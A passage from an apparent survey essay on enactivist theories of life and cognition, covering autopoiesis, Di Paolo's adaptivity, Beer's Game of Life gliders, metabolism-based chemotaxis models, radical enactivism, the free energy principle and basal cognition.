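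The objection is right about where the standard comes from, but it is less clear that its origin affects whether the agent perceives. Fitzpatrick's explanation of how his agent distinguishes widths does not mention anything being at stake for the agent, and it would be the same if every circle contained food that the agent needed. Animals also make distinctions that bring them no benefit. An enactivist can answer that such an animal has other concerns, and that perceiving is something a whole animal does in the course of living. But this answer relies on the disputed step in Jonas's argument, from what keeps a thing going to what matters to it.

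Some modellers have responded by giving their agents a metabolism to maintain. If the metabolism is a number that falls until the agent catches a circle, the experimenter has written one more rule, and an enactivist will say that the danger is only simulated. A robot that really ran down and had to find its own power would be harder to dismiss, but it still would not rebuild its own parts, which Jonas thought essential.

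The experiments therefore make it hard to maintain that only living things can discriminate, steer or respond to their own history. They do not test whether only living things can care about what they discriminate. Whether caring is part of cognition depends partly on how we define cognition, but it is also partly an empirical question. If systems that must keep themselves going can discriminate in ways that others cannot, then having something at stake affects the mechanism and belongs in the explanation. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of system.

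### Protocognition as a middle category

Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues propose to keep the word "cognitive" for living things and to use "protocognition" for intelligent behaviour that comes from an autonomous system's closed organization and is neither mental nor organic. They think protocognition came before life, both logically and historically, so that living things were built out of abilities that already existed. Their examples include the oil droplets, the chemical automata and patterns in the Game of Life. Godfrey-Smith uses a similar word, "proto-cognitive", for bacteria, which Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues would call fully cognitive.

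The term lets a researcher take a droplet's behaviour seriously without implying that the droplet has a mind, and it is more informative than "as if" because it indicates what kind of organization to look for. It also separates cognition from consciousness. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues do not think that a cognitive organism must have a mind, in the sense of being a subject that experiences anything, and they remain agnostic about whether it does.

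But the examples do not fit the definition well. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues require the system's regularities to be preserved in the structure of something that lasts, yet they acknowledge that the solutions in the automata experiments quickly dissipate. Those solutions also depend on a chemist to add every dose, so it is hard to see how they are autonomous. Beer's agent is not alive, but it could not have come before life, because a living person had to make it. The term "protocognition" therefore covers two different categories, systems that are simpler than life and systems that are not alive.

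The reason for reserving cognition for living things is also weak. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues argue that a robot and an animal that both navigate are solving slightly different problems, because differences in their hardware change what has to be computed. That may be true, but the same is true of a bat and a bee, which are both alive. If differences in hardware are enough to separate protocognition from cognition, there should be many kinds of cognition, with no special boundary between the living and the lifeless.

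The new terminology of Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues makes Stewart's claim that everything cognitive is alive true by definition. An opponent can restate the old question by asking whether protocognition and cognition differ in anything besides whether the system is alive. An enactivist will say that they differ in what is at stake for the system, while someone impressed by Beer's agent will say that they don't differ in any way that helps explain the behaviour.

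## Whether self-production is enough for cognition (2000–2026)

Maturana equated living with knowing, and the enactivists who built on his work wanted to say that more sugar is better for a bacterium than less. Autopoiesis, or self-production, cannot justify this by itself, because a system either is autopoietic or is not. Suppose one yeast cell has plenty of sugar in fresh dough, while another, in old dough, has an hour's supply left. Both are producing their parts and membranes, so by Maturana and Varela's definition they are equally autopoietic until the hungry one dies.

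Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) raised this problem against Weber and Varela's account of how organisms come to have purposes. A system can also survive a disturbance without responding to it. The ring in the 1974 model can withstand considerable disturbance, but it does nothing more to maintain itself when it is at risk of breaking down.

### Three repairs

In 2004 Bourgine and Stewart gave up Stewart's view that life and cognition are the same. They defined a system as cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way that satisfies a viability constraint, meaning limits the system has to stay within. On this definition a system can be autopoietic or cognitive without being both, and they proposed that a system that is both is alive. The definition leaves open who sets the limits. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery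 runs low seems to qualify, although an engineer chose the battery and the threshold. Anyone who thinks only living things can be cognitive will find this definition too broad.

The philosopher Michel Bitbol and Luisi, the chemist whose work on self-producing droplets had impressed Varela, published another proposal in the same year. They borrowed the psychologist Jean Piaget's distinction between assimilation, which is taking in something familiar, and accommodation, which is changing oneself to deal with something new. A vesicle that absorbs one raw material and turns it into more membrane can only assimilate, whereas a micro-organism can also change its metabolism to cope with unfamiliar molecules. They concluded that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient, because life also needs at least this minimal cognition.

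This distinguishes bacteria from the vesicles that chemists had made, but it does not solve the problem of the two yeast cells. A cell might change its metabolism to take in a new substance that slowly poisons it. We can call one change an adaptation and another a mistake only if we already have a way to say that some states are better for the cell than others.

Di Paolo addressed that problem directly. He kept autopoiesis and added adaptivity, which concerns where a system is heading as well as where it is. In symbols, let *V* be the set of states in which the system can exist, and let *d* be the distance from its present state to the edge of *V*. If the system did nothing, *d* would change at a rate *v*, which is negative when the system is drifting towards the edge. The system is adaptive if, at least in some circumstances, the following holds whenever *d* is below some margin *m*:

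1. What the system does depends on whether *v* is negative.
2. When *v* is negative, what the system does raises *v*, so that *d* does not reach 0 while it is still falling.

A hypothetical bacterium dies when its energy reserve reaches 0 and begins to respond when the reserve drops below 20 units. It has 15 units left, burns 3 a minute and absorbs 1, so the reserve changes at a rate *v* of −2 units a minute and will run out in seven and a half minutes. If the falling reserve makes the bacterium change direction until it reaches a place where it absorbs 4 units a minute, *v* rises to +1 and the bacterium has been adaptive. A bacterium that drifts into the same place by luck also survives, but it has not been adaptive, because nothing it did depended on *v*.

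The definition gives Di Paolo what autopoiesis lacked, since the hungry yeast cell is now closer to the edge than the well-fed one and moving towards it. It also makes adaptivity a separate requirement. A system can produce itself without being adaptive, and on Di Paolo's account only a system that does both makes sense of its world. The three proposals therefore disagree about some simple cases:

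| Proposal | Is a self-producing vesicle cognitive? | Is a robot that seeks its charger cognitive? | Is a bacterium that swims towards food cognitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgine and Stewart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bitbol and Luisi | No | No | Yes, if its metabolism can adjust to new substances |
| Di Paolo | No | No, unless its own processes also sustain one another | Yes, if it responds to its own drift towards death |

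The philosopher Barrett objects that enactivists define value in purely negative terms. Di Paolo's definition is open to this objection because it describes only how a system avoids the limits of what it can survive. It does not account for a well-fed bacterium preferring one good sugar to another, and people hardly think of their lives as a matter of avoiding death. An enactivist can answer that richer values develop from this one, but the definition does not explain how.

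### The cognitive domain of a glider

While others were adding to Maturana and Varela's theory, Randall Beer worked out what the original version implies for one simple system. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), he proposed treating a glider, a travelling pattern in the Game of Life, as a model of an autopoietic system. A glider has five live squares and changes shape at each step. After four steps it returns to its original shape, one square further along a diagonal. Of the 512 possible patterns in a block of three squares by three, 16 behave like this, and all of them are rotations or reflections of two shapes, which Beer called the wedge and the rocket.

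In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer began by defining the glider's boundary. A live square's next state depends on its eight neighbours, so the five live squares can produce the next shape only if the other squares around them are dead. Beer therefore counted those dead squares as part of the glider, for a total of 22 squares. The dead squares at the edge separate the glider from its surroundings.

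Another 24 squares border the glider. Each can be live or dead, so the glider can have 2<sup>24</sup> (16,777,216) different immediate surroundings. Beer tested a wedge and a rocket in every one of them, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether one of the 16 glider patterns was there at the next step. The wedge survived in 72,440 of them (0.43 percent) and the rocket in 22,496 (0.13 percent).

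He sorted the survivable surroundings into six classes by their effect on the glider. Two classes include empty space and let the glider change as it would have anyway. Of the others, one keeps a wedge from becoming a rocket at the next step without changing its direction, two reverse the glider's direction, and one turns it through a right angle.

The rules of the game determine which members each class has. In one of the classes that reverse the glider, a particular dead square already has three live neighbours and must stay dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, so this square's one neighbour outside the glider must also be live. Similar reasoning shows that six of the outside squares must be dead and that another six must form one of four patterns. The remaining eleven can be live or dead, so the class has 2<sup>11</sup> × 4 = 8,192 members.

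Maturana and Varela used "cognitive domain" for all the interactions a system can go through without losing its identity. In this sense, to know a feature of the environment is to be changed by it and survive. A glider can tell the six classes apart because each changes it differently, but it cannot distinguish two surroundings in the same class. Beer acknowledged that this use of "cognitive" is unusual and controversial, and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

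A glider's current state also reflects its past. Beer showed that a sequence of at most four disturbances can take a glider from any of its 16 states to any other. But the squares around it follow the same rules and react to the glider, so only some sequences can occur. *Bittorio revisited* uses these mutual constraints to derive every possible life of a glider in sufficiently small worlds.

Beer's analysis makes Maturana's claim exact but gives no reason to call the result cognition. One could in principle draw up the same kind of list for anything that some events change and others destroy, including a soap bubble. The analysis also illustrates Di Paolo's complaint. A wedge can survive more than three times as many surroundings as a rocket, so an observer can say that a glider is safer as a wedge. But a glider left to itself alternates between the two shapes regardless of the danger, and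 nothing in it responds to the difference in safety.

### Precariousness

Jonas's argument depends on the idea that an organism can fail to keep itself going. Enactivists call this precariousness, and in 2023 Beer and Di Paolo used the glider to give the idea a more exact form. They distinguished three kinds of fragility:

- Systemic precariousness belongs to a whole that can cease to exist while the material underneath it carries on. If *S* is the set of all states of that material and the whole exists only in a smaller set *V*, the whole is precarious when the material's own laws can take it out of *V*.
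- Processual precariousness belongs to the processes within the whole. A process is precarious if, in otherwise equal conditions, it would stop once the rest of the network no longer supported it.
- Thermodynamic precariousness comes from the tendency of physical things to run down unless energy and matter flow through them.

A yeast cell is precarious in all these ways. A glider is systemically precarious, because a collision can destroy it while the grid keeps working as before. Its processes are precarious too, since a dead square comes alive only if the glider's earlier activity has left it with three live neighbours. But the ordinary rules of the game do not involve energy, so a glider cannot run out of it and would cross an empty grid forever.

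Beer and Di Paolo traced these differences to what a modeller builds into a system. Whatever is built in cannot fall apart, so only what emerges from something else needs maintaining. Nothing can harm Varela's Bittorio, for example, because it is a ring by definition. Similarly, if a programmer declares a simulated animal dead when its energy level reaches zero, its body does not fall apart, because the programmer defined the body separately from the energy.

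Gliders form by chance from random arrangements of live squares. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (Beer, 2020) explained how their density changes over time from the rates at which they form, persist and perish. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) then worked out a glider's limits from its organization. It listed every event that can occur in a glider, such as a square coming alive or staying dead, and recorded which events make which others possible, producing a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Fitting these processes together recovered the glider's shapes and the same six classes that Beer had found by trying every possibility.

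To find the conditions under which a glider survives, Beer and colleagues had to include a second layer of surrounding squares, because a moving glider enters squares whose next state depends on those beyond them. With that layer, there are 78 squares in total. By their count, the glider survives the next step in only about one in 790 of the arrangements that contain one.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a modeller must always decide when a simulated organism dies, because nobody wrote a rule for the death of gliders. Beer and colleagues admit that some choice remains. They treat a glider as destroyed if its organization breaks down at all, and counting one that immediately re-forms as a survivor would move the boundary between survival and destruction.

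Their result also affects how to read Di Paolo's definition. The edge depends partly on squares in the second layer, which the glider cannot sense. If adaptive systems had to detect their own limits, even a much more sophisticated creature might not count as adaptive. Beer and colleagues point to earlier models in which systems behave adaptively without detecting their limits, or rely on something that usually indicates danger, although such behaviour may be more fragile.

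### Steering by metabolism

Bacteria raise the same issue. *Escherichia coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling to face a random direction. It tumbles less when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it tends to move towards the source. Varela had said that sugar is food for a bacterium only because of its metabolism. But in 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest and ignores others it digests readily. He concluded that the bacterium responds to whatever fits its receptors. If so, its metabolism makes the sugar useful but does not guide its swimming, and it could swim to a chemical it cannot digest and starve there.

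Later experiments complicated this conclusion. Adler had found that glycerol does not attract *E. coli*, although the bacterium digests it, but Igor Zhulin and his colleagues observed attraction to it at similar concentrations. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the digestion of an attractant eliminates only the attraction to that chemical.

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, asked how much a metabolism could do without any sensors. Their model metabolism is one overall reaction, in which a catalyst turns an energy source and a raw material into more catalyst and some waste. The catalyst also degrades, so its concentration falls when supplies run short. At each step, the simulated bacterium's chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of catalyst. It therefore wanders at random when food is scarce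 until it reaches a place with more, where it tumbles so often that it stays there.

They placed 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square world, and most gathered around a patch of food. When the experimenters spread a second food everywhere, the bacteria no longer gathered at the patch, because they could thrive wherever they were. With two patches of different foods, a chemical that blocked digestion of one food made the bacteria leave that patch but not the other. The same sort of chemical repelled bacteria that had food all around them. All four results match observations of real bacteria.

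Two further experiments tested what else the mechanism could do. In one, the bacteria could not use a food on the right of the world until they had picked up another substance on the left, and only those that had done so stayed near the food. In the other, the energy source and the raw material increased in different directions, and there was a patch of poison. Over 50 runs, 5,000 bacteria collected where the combination suited their metabolism, rather than where either resource was most concentrated. A bacterium of this kind can respond sensibly to a poison that neither it nor its ancestors have met, because it responds to what the poison does to it.

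The model supports Varela's account of food, since a chemical attracts these bacteria only while they can use it. Egbert and colleagues present it as a proof that such steering is possible, and they chose its reaction rates by hand to produce the behaviour they wanted. Swimming uses no energy in the model, so a bacterium whose metabolism has almost stopped swims as well as ever. The membrane is assumed rather than produced by the bacterium, so the bacterium is not autopoietic in the full sense.

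Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared this sort of steering with steering that ignores metabolism. In his model, food turns into metabolites, which help produce more metabolites and also decay. The cell dies if its metabolites run out and bursts if they exceed a limit. Egbert added the limit so that eating as much as possible would not always be best. He searched for the best settings for four steering rules and tested each rule from many starting combinations of food and metabolites.

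| The cell responds to | What happens |
|---|---|
| The concentration of food | It seeks a fixed level of food, and dies if it is so starved that it first needs more |
| The concentration of metabolites | It goes on seeking food for too long and may then burst |
| The rate at which metabolites are rising or falling | It survives more starting conditions than with either rule above, but sometimes ends up close to death |
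| The rate of change when metabolites are low, and food when they are high | It survives the most starting conditions and settles at a safer level |

The cell that ignored its metabolism survived from more starting conditions than the one that responded to its level of metabolites, so responding to one's own state is not always an advantage. It helped when the cell responded to whether that level was rising or falling, which is close to what Di Paolo's definition requires. This is because the rate of change depends on both the food and the state of the metabolism, and a cell that can detect only one of these will sometimes do the wrong thing.

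All four cells can die, so all four have the same thing at stake, yet the cell that responds only to food steers exactly as it would if it could not die. Having something at stake affects a system's behaviour only when some mechanism makes the system sensitive to it. Egbert's comparison supports including such a mechanism in the explanation, but it does not support the claim that precariousness provides one automatically.

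Egbert (2023), in *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, calls behaviour of this kind "self-sensitive". It may not need a cell. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, models self-moving droplets as adaptively preserving themselves. Artificial Life 2026's *High-Level Conference Schedule* lists *Mapping the Adaptive Capacity of a Viability-Seeking Protocell*, in which Yan Kolezhitskiy, Claire Postlethwaite and Egbert study a simple artificial cell. The title suggests that modellers now map adaptivity in detail, whereas Di Paolo introduced it mainly to repair a philosophical argument.

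### The regress objection

Enactivists often say that an adaptive organism monitors and evaluates its own condition. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues ask how a simple organism could do this. Suppose a bacterium's energy is falling and a protein changes shape as a result. If this change is how the bacterium evaluates its condition, the evaluation is itself a structural change. But if structural changes mean something only once the organism has evaluated them, this one needs a further evaluation, which is another structural change, and so on without end.

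An enactivist could end the series by supposing that the bacterium feels its condition, but would then have to explain where the feeling comes from. A separate evaluating system inside the bacterium would need the same kind of explanation. The remaining possibility is that a blind mechanism does the evaluating, and Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues ask whether we would then still have any reason to speak of a mind.

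The best enactivist reply is that no separate act of evaluation takes place. Egbert and colleagues, including the prominent enactivists Barandiaran and Di Paolo, describe their simulated bacteria as continually evaluating their surroundings, and they locate that evaluation in how the metabolism affects movement. The metabolism produces the catalyst, and the catalyst changes how often the bacterium tumbles, so no other part of the cell has to interpret it as a report on the metabolism. Something similar may happen in real bacteria, because fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the motor that drives *E. coli* and makes tumbling more likely.

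This reply stops the regress, because Di Paolo's definition only requires a system to respond differently to different tendencies, and a chemical reaction can do that without anything to interpret it. But the mechanism is still blind. The float in a cistern also responds to the water level without an interpreter, and nobody thinks the cistern cares how full it is. Enactivists can say that the bacterium, unlike the cistern, regulates the process that produces it. To show why this turns regulation into evaluation, they need Jonas's argument, including its disputed step from what keeps a thing going to what matters to it.

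Their own model gives little support for that step. Egbert and colleagues note that the bacteria could gather around food even if the catalyst did not promote its own production. A simpler reaction, in which food turns into a substance that makes the bacterium tumble, would produce much of the same behaviour. An enactivist can still insist that only the self-producing version has anything to evaluate, but the way the bacteria move is poor evidence for that claim.

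## How the continuity claim lost support, and what took its place (2005–2026)

Some enactivists also criticized Jonas's step from what keeps an organism going to what matters to it. They agreed that cognition needs no inner representations but denied that a bacterium has meanings or concerns. From about 2005 they developed alternatives, while other researchers looked for ways to relate life and mind without relying on Jonas at all.

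### Minds without content

Philosophers say that a mental state has content if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. A baker's belief that the oven is hot has content, because the belief is false if the oven is cold. Daniel Hutto began to call for a "radical" enactivism in 2005. He and Erik Myin argued in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that simple minds have no mental states with content.

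Hutto and Myin's main argument is that nobody has explained how mere covariation turns into something that can be false. Scientists often say that one thing carries information about another when the two vary together, as the number of rings in a trunk varies with the age of the tree. But if a drought leaves a tree one ring short, only the forester who counts the rings makes a mistake. Similarly, the level of a chemical inside a bacterium may rise and fall with the sugar outside, but anyone who thinks the bacterium represents the sugar must explain how that representation could be false. Hutto and Myin think content arrives with shared human practices, above all language, which provide public standards for getting things right.

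This is awkward for enactivists who speak of sense-making. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues summarize the objection that evaluating one's circumstances or finding meaning in them seems to require representing them, and enactivists had promised to do without representation.

Hutto and Myin replace it with "ur-intentionality", which is directedness without content. A fly that swerves around an obstacle is responding to the obstacle, because natural selection favoured ancestors that responded to such things. The fly can fail by hitting the obstacle, but this failure is not a false belief. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues illustrate the idea with a colony whose members, unlike the birds in a flock, can no longer live without one another. The colony's behaviour would help the whole survive, although nothing in it has an overall view of the situation.

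They object that it is unclear how this machinery, which has no meaning or experience, could give rise to a mind that has either. Hutto and Myin do use language to explain how content arises, but language does little to explain experience, which many animals without language presumably have. ALife faces a further difficulty. If directedness depends on a history of selection, a newly assembled protocell has no directedness, however well it steers. Beer's simulated agent, which evolved over thousands of generations of selection, would seem to have a better claim to it.

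### Organisms without purposes

The Chilean philosopher Mario Villalobos thought Hutto and Myin had not gone far enough. He and several colleagues returned to Maturana's original theory, in which an organism's structure alone determines how it responds to whatever it meets. On this strict "autopoietic theory of cognition", organisms have no goals or norms and are not directed at anything. Villalobos and Dave Ward argued in 2016 that Jonas had projected the purposes people find in their own lives onto living things in general.

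Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues compare the impression that organisms pursue goals with the impression that the sun goes round the Earth. People also say that a virus looks for a host, though it only drifts until it meets one. The comparison is not entirely fair to enactivists. Astronomers stopped believing that the sun goes round the Earth because they had a better account of the same observations. Enactivists already accept the mechanical account of how a bacterium swims, and say that the purpose lies in how the mechanism sustains itself.

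The regress objection does not apply to the strict theory, because on that theory a cell doesn't evaluate anything. But Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to explain how a starving yeast cell can be worse off than a well-fed one, and the strict theory loses that explanation. Villalobos can reply that "worse off" describes the observer's interest in the cell, but he then has to explain why biologists readily agree about which cells are in trouble when they have no personal interest in most of them.

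Both groups of critics rejected Thompson's deep continuity, the view that every cell has something like human concern. They kept the idea that cognition begins with life but removed meaning from its early stages. Villalobos subtitled a 2013 paper "Bases for a proper naturalistic continuity", and Oest counts radical enactivism among the views that treat life–mind continuity as a central feature.

Others weakened the continuity claim in the opposite way. Huffermann (2025), in *Viver é um modo teleologicamente constituído de ser*, keeps purposes and sense-making but argues that other self-organizing systems can have them too, so a cognitive agent need not be a biological individual. This is close to strong continuity without weak continuity, the position of the engineer who thinks her robot has a simple mind but is not alive.

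### Autonomous systems that compute

An organism without purposes looks much like a machine, and Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues note the irony that a return to Maturana, who opposed computational theories of mind, led back to computation. Villalobos and the philosopher Joe Dewhurst connected Maturana's ideas to computation in papers published in 2017 and 2018. They began with Bittorio, a ring-shaped cellular automaton that Varela, Thompson and Rosch had used to illustrate a theory opposed to computationalism, even though cellular automata are a textbook example of computation. Dewhurst and Villalobos attributed this puzzle to an assumption both sides shared, that computing means operating on representations. Anyone who accepts this assumption and rejects representations must also reject computation.

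The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had meanwhile defined computation in a way that does not require representation. On his account, a physical system computes if its function is to turn some states into others by a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they consist of or stand for. An AND gate, for example, outputs a high voltage only when both its input voltages are high. It follows this rule whether it is part of a payroll system or wired to a battery on a workbench, where its voltages stand for nothing. By this standard Bittorio computes, and an enactivist can say so without attributing any representations to it.

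Enactivists had also contrasted autonomous systems with computers, which they thought of as controlled from outside. Villalobos and Dewhurst replied that a physical Turing machine can satisfy the enactivists' own criteria for autonomy, because what it writes affects what it later reads, so its operations lead to further operations of the same machine. Someone who alters a symbol on the tape disturbs the machine, much as a digit from the soup disturbs Bittorio, but the machine's table determines how it responds. "Input" is then an observer's description, as Maturana had said it was for the nervous system.

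This is a good answer to the blanket claim that nothing computational can be autonomous, but it also shows that operational closure alone is easy to achieve. Enactivists will also require precariousness, and Villalobos and Dewhurst only briefly suggested that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. Functions are another problem for them, because Piccinini's definition of computation requires functions, while strict autopoietic theory holds that functions exist only for an observer. Dewhurst later proposed a version of the definition without functions, but that makes it harder to explain why a stone rolling downhill is not computing.

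This claim is stronger than Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues' own claim that organisms can be described as computing. Both make it possible to combine views that once seemed incompatible. Dodig Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, holds that all living systems, including single cells, are cognitive, and that cognition consists in transforming information embodied in their physical structure. This is half of Stewart's equation, that everything alive is cognitive, expressed in the vocabulary of information that Maturana had tried to eliminate.

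### Self-maintenance as inference

The most ambitious replacement is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed for brains and later extended to anything that lasts. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes a system under this principle as something that appears to perform approximate Bayesian inference on its environment. Bayesian inference means revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in.

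An organism can survive in only a small share of the conditions it might meet. Let *s* be what its senses register at some moment, and *p*(*s*) the probability of *s* for an organism of its kind. Friston calls −ln *p*(*s*) the surprise of *s*. A fish on a beach is in a very surprising state, whatever it feels. An organism that keeps its surprise low stays in the conditions typical of its kind, which for the most part means staying alive. But finding *p*(*s*) requires adding up every possible cause of *s*, which is usually impractical. Friston therefore uses another quantity, the free energy *F*, which is easier to work out and never smaller than the surprise:

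*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x*|*s*)] ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

Here *x* is the hidden state of the world, *q*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the organism's internal state encodes, and *p*(*x*|*s*) is the set that Bayes' rule would give after *s*. *D* measures how far *q*(*x*) is from *p*(*x*|*s*). It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so *F* is never less than surprise. An organism can lower *F* by changing its internal state, which brings *q*(*x*) closer to *p*(*x*|*s*), or by acting, which changes *s*.

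Suppose that bacteria of some kind spend 90 percent of their time in rich water and the rest in poor water. Their receptors register sugar in 80 percent of moments in rich water and 20 percent in poor water. The overall probability of sugar is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the probability of no sugar is 0.26. One of these bacteria now registers no sugar:

| Situation | Encoded probability of rich water | Surprise | *D* | *F* |
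|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sugar, internal state unchanged | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 1.47 |
| No sugar, internal state revised | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| It swims, finds sugar and revises again | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The bacterium can lower the upper bound on its surprise only so far by revising its internal state, and it has to swim to lower the surprise itself.

Friston argued in 2013 that this description applies to anything that persists and has a "Markov blanket", a set of states that separates inside from outside. Once the blanket's states are known, the outside gives no further information about the inside, and the inside gives none about the outside. If he is right, the same inequality applies to a cell maintaining its membrane and a person working out where a noise is coming from, and mind would be an enriched version of life.

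Critics reply that the inequality applies to far too much. Baltieri and colleagues warn that without further constraints everything might count as a system. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020), by Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg, works out such a description for the Watt governor. One can describe the governor as predicting the engine's speed, but the description adds nothing to the mechanics except a way of talking. Bruineberg and others also complained that Friston's supporters conflate the Markov blanket as a statistical tool in a scientist's model with the blanket as a physical boundary in the world.

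Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues had offered a partial answer in 2018. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam gradually fall into step, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kirchhoff's group called this "mere" active inference. They called an organism's inference "adaptive" because its model also covers the consequences of actions it might take. This does separate organisms from clocks, but only because of the added condition about possible actions. Adaptivity played the same role when Di Paolo added it to autopoiesis.

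The mathematics is also in dispute. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai found in 2021 that several steps in Friston's derivation do not hold in general, and Friston and two colleagues replied that these observations concerned an early formulation. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer raised an enactivist objection in 2022, arguing that the principle suits systems that keep returning to a fixed range of states, whereas organisms change what they need as they develop. A caterpillar that stayed in the states typical of caterpillars would never become a butterfly. Supporters can reply that the model itself changes over longer periods, but they then have to explain what guides that change.

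Friston often defends the principle by comparing it with the principle of least action in physics. Experiments don't test least action directly, but they do test the models that physicists build with it. This defence protects Friston's principle from refutation but makes it poor evidence for continuity, because if any lasting thing fits the description, it is no discovery that bacteria and brains both fit.

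### The defence by Kirchhoff and Froese

Kirchhoff and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese recognized much of this in 2017. In *Where There is Life There is Mind*, they pointed out that the free energy principle gives no single answer about life and mind. If inference requires content, few living things have minds, and if it doesn't, minds exist nearly everywhere, including in things that are not alive. On either reading, having a mind is independent of being alive. They thought enactivism could supply what the principle lacked.

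Kirchhoff and Froese accepted the second reading but restricted it by requiring autopoiesis and adaptivity. Something has a mind, in their basic sense, if it minimizes free energy while producing itself and regulating its own chances of survival. This excludes the pendulum clocks, which do not produce themselves. They also adopted the idea of a basic mind without content, so Hutto and Myin's objection does not apply to their account. They concluded that strong continuity is the best account of how life and mind are related. According to Oest, they treated sense-making as the minimal form of mind and held that sentience and consciousness came later in evolution, with nervous systems. In papers of 2009 and 2011, Froese and Di Paolo had instead held that cognition itself needs a nervous system.

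The defence is consistent, but it again relies on autopoiesis and adaptivity. The free energy principle gives readers who doubt that self-production has anything to do with mind no new reason to change their view. The conclusion has also become modest. If having a mind means regulating oneself without meaning or feeling anything, hardly anyone will deny that bacteria have minds, though many will question the need for the word "mind".

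Whether the two approaches are compatible is unsettled. In *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, Bogotá explores whether they can be integrated, against critics who think they cannot.

### When a system can count as a reasoner

Supporters and critics of the principle both need to know when a physical thing can legitimately be described as drawing inferences. Nathaniel Virgo, Biehl and Simon McGregor gave an exact condition in 2021. They define an interpretation as something that assigns a belief to each state of the system, where a belief is a set of probabilities for some hypotheses. An interpretation also includes a model of how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. It is consistent if, whenever a signal changes the system's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the signal.

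A cell with a small chemical store is enough to show how this works. Each second, the store gains one unit if the cell meets sugar and loses one if it doesn't. The hypotheses are that the water is rich, in which case sugar arrives in two-thirds of all seconds, or poor, in which case it arrives in one-third. Let *n* be the number of units above some reference level, and interpret level *n* as odds of 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 1 that the water is rich:

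| Level *n* | Odds on rich water | Probability of rich water |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Sugar is twice as likely in rich water as in poor water, so by Bayes' rule the odds that the water is rich double each time the cell meets sugar and halve with each second without it. The store moves up or down one level to match, as the interpretation requires. But if the store is full at level 3 and more sugar arrives, the level stays at 3, while by Bayes' rule the odds should rise to 16 to 1. The interpretation is then no longer consistent, and since every real store is finite, no real cell fits it perfectly.

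A description can therefore fail this condition, whereas it was not obvious that one could fail the free energy principle. But more than one description can meet the condition. The unlimited store can equally well stand for odds of 3<sup>*n*</sup> to 1, if sugar arrives in three-quarters of seconds in rich water and one-quarter in poor water, and nothing inside the cell favours either reading. Every system, even a stone, also has a trivial interpretation that assigns all its states the same belief about something the signals have no bearing on. Biehl and Virgo then required that the system's actions also serve a goal, given its beliefs. This rules out more descriptions, though an observer still chooses the goal. Consistency is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient, since a stone can have it, and it does not depend on whether the system is alive.

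### Basal cognition

Other researchers set the definitions aside and studied organisms. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer distinguish two starting points for a science of cognition. Researchers can begin with human thought and ask which other creatures have something similar (the "anthropogenic" approach), or begin with the principles of biology and work up to the human case (the "biogenic" approach). Lyon and Keijzer compare the anthropogenic approach to the Gram stain, a violet dye that reveals certain differences between bacterial cell walls. Biologists once took these differences to mark a major division in nature, but later found that the two groups exchange genes and are much more alike than the dye suggests. Lyon and Keijzer think that starting from human cognition has likewise made a few features look like the whole subject.

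They insist that this is a choice of method, not a belief about what cognition ultimately is. The field that grew out of this approach, now called basal cognition by its members, looks for learning, memory and decision in bacteria, fungi, plants and single cells. In 2016, for example, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine, a bitter but harmless substance, to reach their food. At first the moulds crossed slowly, but after several days they crossed as fast as moulds on a plain bridge. They still hesitated at caffeine, and after two days without quinine they hesitated at quinine again. A tired or damaged organism would have been slow with both substances and would not have recovered its aversion, so the result is good evidence of habituation, a simple form of learning, in an organism with no nerve cells.

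Unlike Jonas's argument, such claims can be tested by experiment, and they can fail. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings learn to associate a breeze from a fan with light, but in 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and did not find the effect.

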